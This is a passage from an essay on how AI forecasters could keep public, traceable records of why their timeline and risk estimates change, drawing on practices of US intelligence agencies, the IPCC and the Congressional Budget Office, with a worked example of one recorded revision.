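But the forecasters were not independent, because they read the same news. If a new AI system is much better than they expected, they should all move their forecasts earlier, and ten moves then contain little more information than one. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by adjusting their margins of error for forecasts of the same event. On that view, the chart has only three observations, a move earlier, then later, then earlier again. Someone who had expected each period's direction to continue would have been wrong both times, so there is no sign that the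 direction was predictable.

A predictable move in a median date can also be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it has not arrived already. The median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves one year later every year until AGI arrives. The small chance that AGI arrives during the year balances this predictable shift. Some of the movement toward later dates in 2025 may have this explanation, but probably not all of it, since Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to December 2030 in about a year.

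The data are also rough. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates, and it included some people whose definitions of AGI only loosely match.

Forecasters influence one another as well as reacting to the same news, which could also explain the pattern. Kokotajlo's August 2025 change followed a conversation with Greenblatt, who is on the same chart. If they had separately noticed the same slow progress, their agreement would show that two careful people read the evidence alike. If one mostly deferred to the other, a reader who treated the shifts in their medians as two separate opinions would count one opinion twice. Readers could distinguish these cases only from the forecasters' stated reasons, because the chart looks the same in both.

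## Keeping a public record of revisions

In 2026, Eli Lifland could still explain a July 2022 revision because he had written down the reason at the time. Several older institutions routinely keep such records, and AI forecasters could copy some of their practices.

### Intelligence Community Directive 203

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies produced a badly flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, it was one of several assessments in which analysts stated how confident they were without explaining why. After this failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law requiring checks on the quality of intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out the resulting rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

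ODNI's current *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets nine standards for analysis, the seventh of which covers revisions. Analysts must state whether their main judgements differ from those already published and explain how "new information or different reasoning" led to their judgements. The explanation can be short but should not be boilerplate. Daily reports need to mention only what has changed.

The standard requires what this reference calls a named explanation, and it usefully separates new data from new arguments. It doesn't require an estimate of how much each cause contributed. Each agency evaluates its own reports and sends ODNI a yearly account. ODNI runs further reviews and prepares findings for Congress. Analysts can take complaints to an independent ombuds. Most of the reports are secret, so the public can't check them.

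Two studies provide some evidence on how consistently reviewers apply the directive. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, asked postgraduate students to rate reports on invented intelligence problems. Agreement among untrained students was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement in a second group, which first practised on a sample report, was 0.61, though that figure comes from only ten reports and is very uncertain. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 trained raters assess 64 reports. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater and 0.61 for the average of three raters, so they recommended using at least three.

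Both studies left out the seventh standard because their invented problems had no earlier reports to compare against, so they give no direct evidence that requiring analysts to explain changes works. But if a single reviewer can't reliably judge the reasoning in a report, they probably can't reliably judge the explanation of a revision either.

### The IPCC's traceable accounts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes large reviews of climate science several years apart. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Authors may also include their assumptions and explain how they combined different lines of evidence. Review Editors help ensure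 that authors use the IPCC's terms for uncertainty consistently.

A traceable account explains why the authors hold a view, but not why that view has changed since the last report. Suppose one report bases a finding on "limited evidence" with "medium agreement", and the next bases it on "robust evidence" with "medium agreement". A reader can infer that the evidence improved, but must compare the two chapters to find out which studies account for the change. The authors could save readers that work by naming those studies in a sentence or two.

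The guidance also warns that estimates can become anchored on earlier versions, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their individual assessments before discussing them. If a publisher kept those first assessments, it could later tell which conclusions authors drew from the evidence and which they reached after hearing one another.

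The IPCC and ODNI both define terms for likelihood as probability ranges, which AI developers often don't do. "Very unlikely" means 0–10% in the IPCC's guidance but 5–20% in ODNI's directive, so a record that uses such terms has to state which scale it follows. Neither scale would suit the risk of an AI catastrophe, because even the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%.

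### US budget projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes nonpartisan projections for the US Congress, names each cause of a change in its projections and reports how much each contributed. In February, CBO (2026) projected that deficits over 2026–2035 would total $1.4 trillion more than it had expected in January 2025, a rise of 6%.

CBO sorts the causes of such revisions into new laws, changes to its economic forecast, and "technical" changes, which cover all other causes. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) gives the amounts for new laws and the economic forecast. CBO's summary divides the same revision by policy. In the table, the technical and "everything else" figures are each the $1.4 trillion total minus the published amounts.

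| Divided by kind of cause | $ trillion | Divided by policy | $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laws | +3.4 | 2025 tax and spending act | +4.7 |
| Economic forecast | +0.7 | Immigration actions | +0.5 |
| Technical changes | −2.7 | Higher tariffs | −3.0 |
| | | Everything else | −0.8 |
| Total | +1.4 | Total | +1.4 |

Both divisions are legitimate. If a tax cut changes economic growth, the budget effect of that growth counts under the economic forecast in the first division and under the tax cut in the second. CBO (2026) explained in a paper on its methods that its standard estimate of the 2025 act had left out such effects, along with the extra interest on the debt. Similarly, when a new measurement leads to a new parameter, an AI forecaster can credit the resulting change in the estimate to either one, as long as the choice is consistent throughout the record.

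CBO's label "technical" can mislead. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that the category includes immigration policies set by the executive branch. It presumably also includes tariffs that the president raised without a new law. A reader could easily mistake the $2.7 trillion reduction for an improvement in CBO's methods. A publisher of AI risk estimates would create the same confusion if it grouped changes in government policy with corrections to its model under "other".

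CBO also states the cutoff dates for the information it used. The February projections reflect trade policy as of 20 November 2025, economic developments as of 3 December and the budget effects of laws in place on 14 January. Between 26 February and 25 March, CBO posted corrections to the report or its data files on four dates and noted each one on the report's page. Readers can therefore tell whether CBO changed a figure to fix an error or to respond to news.

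CBO makes these divisions itself, but Congress can question them. In a review of its own transparency, CBO (2026) reported publishing answers to 37 questions that members sent after hearings in 2025. Outside experts also review its work, and it plans to publish more of its models' source code.

CBO regularly compares its projections with what happened. The projections assume that laws will stay the same, so before checking its projections for 2025, CBO (2026) adjusted them for laws passed after they were made. AI forecasts that assume no government will slow development would need a similar adjustment if one did. These comparisons measure how accurate the projections were, but not whether CBOTcorrectly divided a revision among its causes.

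After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His April 2024 review recommended that staff routinely highlight large forecast errors and their sources, especially errors not caused by unexpected changes in standard inputs such as energy prices. Explaining an error differs from explaining a revision, but both require a record of the old forecast and its assumptions.

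### Logging forecasts as programmers log code

*We need Git for AI Timelines*, the essay that criticised Kokotajlo's explanation of his April revision, contains the most concrete proposal for a record of revisions in the discussion of AI forecasts. Git is software that programmers use to track changes. They submit each change with a message explaining it, and Git keeps every earlier version with its date and author. The essay proposes that forecasters keep their probability distributions for an agreed milestone in a shared public folder and log every revision in this way.

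The essay mainly criticized quarterly updates for combining too many changes and going out of date too quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days after the April update.

Smaller updates would also make attribution much easier. Suppose a forecaster submits a new doubling time in February and a new required time horizon in March. A program could rerun the model after each change and record, in order, how far each one moved the predicted date. This would take almost no extra work. The size of each effect would still depend on the order of the changes, but it would be the order in which the forecaster actually made them.

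This would not work for an overall forecast, because no program can calculate what a person believes. Git also does not ensure that the reasons for a change are good. Programmers can and do submit messages like "fixed stuff because it now works", which the essay compares to Kokotajlo's reason, that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The analogy also fails when people disagree, because two forecasters can reasonably keep different dates, while two programmers who change the same line of code have to settle on one version.

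Kokotajlo replied that the proposal differed from the AI Futures Project's practice in having many forecasters share a platform and make smaller, more frequent updates. His group could make smaller updates on its own website whenever it liked, and he said he would consider it. But he wanted to reduce effort and was wary of committing to something that might "prove to be a pain".

Frequent logging could also encourage forecasters to react to every new AI system, and people already tend to overreact to weak evidence. But a log would help expose this habit, because the statistical test for excessive movement requires hundreds of revisions to the probability of the same event, far more than quarterly announcements can provide.

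### Tracking assumptions and choosing when to update

A log of changes doesn't show which estimates should have changed but didn't. To address this, the risk modellers at the 2026 workshop described by Jackson and colleagues proposed recording the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it. For example, a modeller might write, "Attackers make 50 attempts a year, based on two incident reports, low confidence." If one of those reports turns out to be wrong, the modeller can find every parameter that relied on it. An outsider can also ask why a parameter stayed the same after its main evidence was discredited.

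The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Possible triggers for an update include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule alone could be too slow when AI is changing quickly and could waste effort when it isn't.

Updating soon after an important event also makes changes easier to attribute, because fewer other causes have had time to accumulate. The AI Futures Project may have done this in November. It numbered that update "Q3.5", which suggests the update fell outside the quarterly schedule, and the largest cause of the update was METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

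If forecasters revise an estimate only when an event triggers a revision, they will miss the revision they should make when an expected milestone fails to arrive. A sensible policy would be to list the triggers in advance and also update the estimate on a fixed date each quarter.

### A worked record

The table lists the fields an outsider would need to trace a revision, filled in for one line of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 announcement, in which Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

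| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new estimate | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder: late 2029, then mid-2028 |
| Definition | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Conditions | Not supplied: whether the date allows for governments slowing AI development |
| Dates | Published April 2026. Not supplied: when Kokotajlo changed the parameter, and the cut-off date for evidence |
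| What changed | The required 80% time horizon, from 3 years to 1 |
| Cause | The "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. Not supplied: what it did that was impressive |
| Size | Not supplied |
| Order of calculation | Not supplied |
| Remaining judgement | Not supplied: how far Kokotajlo moved the model's date by hand |
| Version of model and data | Version 1.1 of METR's time horizons. Not supplied: the version of the group's own model, and the values of some minor changes |

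The announcement is fairly complete on what changed and almost silent on how much the change mattered. A few runs of the model could have filled in the size and the order. Only Kokotajlo could supply the missing details about his reasons, but a few sentences would probably have been enough. An entry by an imaginary forecaster might read:

> On 12 February the new system finished six of ten projects that I had expected to require a much longer time horizon. I cut the required horizon from three years to one. The model already included the new doubling time, and this change moved the median seven months earlier. I made no further adjustment.

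A critic who argues that the projects were unusually easy could now restore the 3 years and see what difference that makes. The entry also explains why the system's performance was surprising given its time horizon, so readers can judge whether the forecaster counted the same evidence twice.

The record should have a line for any part of a revision that the listed causes don't explain. If they account for 14 months of an 18-month revision, the forecaster should enter the other four as unexplained instead of overstating the effects of those causes.

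The same fields would work for a developer's risk rating, with a stated range of probabilities for each rating word. The change logs that the EU's Code of Practice requires already cover the reason, date and version number, so the main additions would be the size of each cause's effect and the order in which the effects were calculated.

### Effort and false precision

Keeping detailed records takes time. Almost all of CBO's staff spend some time on transparency, and the agency says it has to balance this work against answering Congress promptly. A few forecasters can't do as much. Directive 203 is a reasonable compromise because it allows short explanations and doesn't require regular reports to confirm that nothing has changed.

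A forecaster could also save effort by logging only revisions of at least three months. Ten one-month revisions in the same direction would then go unrecorded, although together they move the date by ten months. To prevent this, the forecaster should measure each change from the last logged estimate and make an entry whenever the difference reaches three months.

Some numbers in a record will look more certain than they are. The workshop participants warned that very detailed risk models can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, and a detailed breakdown of a revision can do the same. In the simplified calculation for Kokotajlo's revision, the lower required horizon accounted for 30% or about 18% of the change, depending on whether the doublings speed up. Recording "between a sixth and a third" would reflect that uncertainty better than either figure. For an overall forecast,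 the forecaster may know only that a factor explains "most of the change" or "very little of it".

A rough entry is still useful. A reader who learns that a benchmark result caused most of a revision can examine that result first, even without knowing whether it accounted for 60% or 80% of the change.

### Reasons invented to fill a field

If a form has a space for a reason, people will usually write one, whether or not they know what changed their minds. The directive's rule against boilerplate doesn't solve this, because a forecaster can sincerely give a specific reason that is wrong. The form should accept "I don't know" and show when the forecaster wrote the explanation. Readers can then give less weight to a reason written six months after the revision.

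A public record could also distort the forecasts. A benchmark result is easier to defend than a hunch or a conversation with a colleague, so forecasters might give benchmarks too much weight. They might also leave an estimate unchanged to avoid having to justify a new one. The directive and the IPCC's guidance both warn against sticking too closely to earlier judgements. A publisher can reduce this pressure by accepting "a hunch" as a reason, if the forecaster labels it as one and says how much it changed the estimate.

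### Sensitive evidence

Because AI developers have to withhold some evidence, the workshop participants favoured several levels of disclosure, with general findings for the public and details for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which tend to be more sensitive.

That advice works badly for explaining revisions, though it may be good for explaining where a risk comes from. A model's structure can stay the same from one edition to the next while the parameter values change, so the public would see only the structure, which had not caused the revision. A trusted reviewer could instead rerun the model with the old and new values and publish the effect. The public entry might read, "A withheld test result raised the risk estimate by half. The reviewer has seen the result and repeated the calculation." Readers would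 still have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters. The workshop report recommends that no organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it.

Developers may also worry about legal liability. If a company records that an incident doubled its estimate of some risk, and the harm later occurs, the entry could be used against it in court. The participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for sharing information through a neutral third party, since companies had hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

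Such protection should be narrow. It could stop a court from penalising a company for publishing an entry, but still let the court hold the company responsible for what it did after learning that the risk had doubled.
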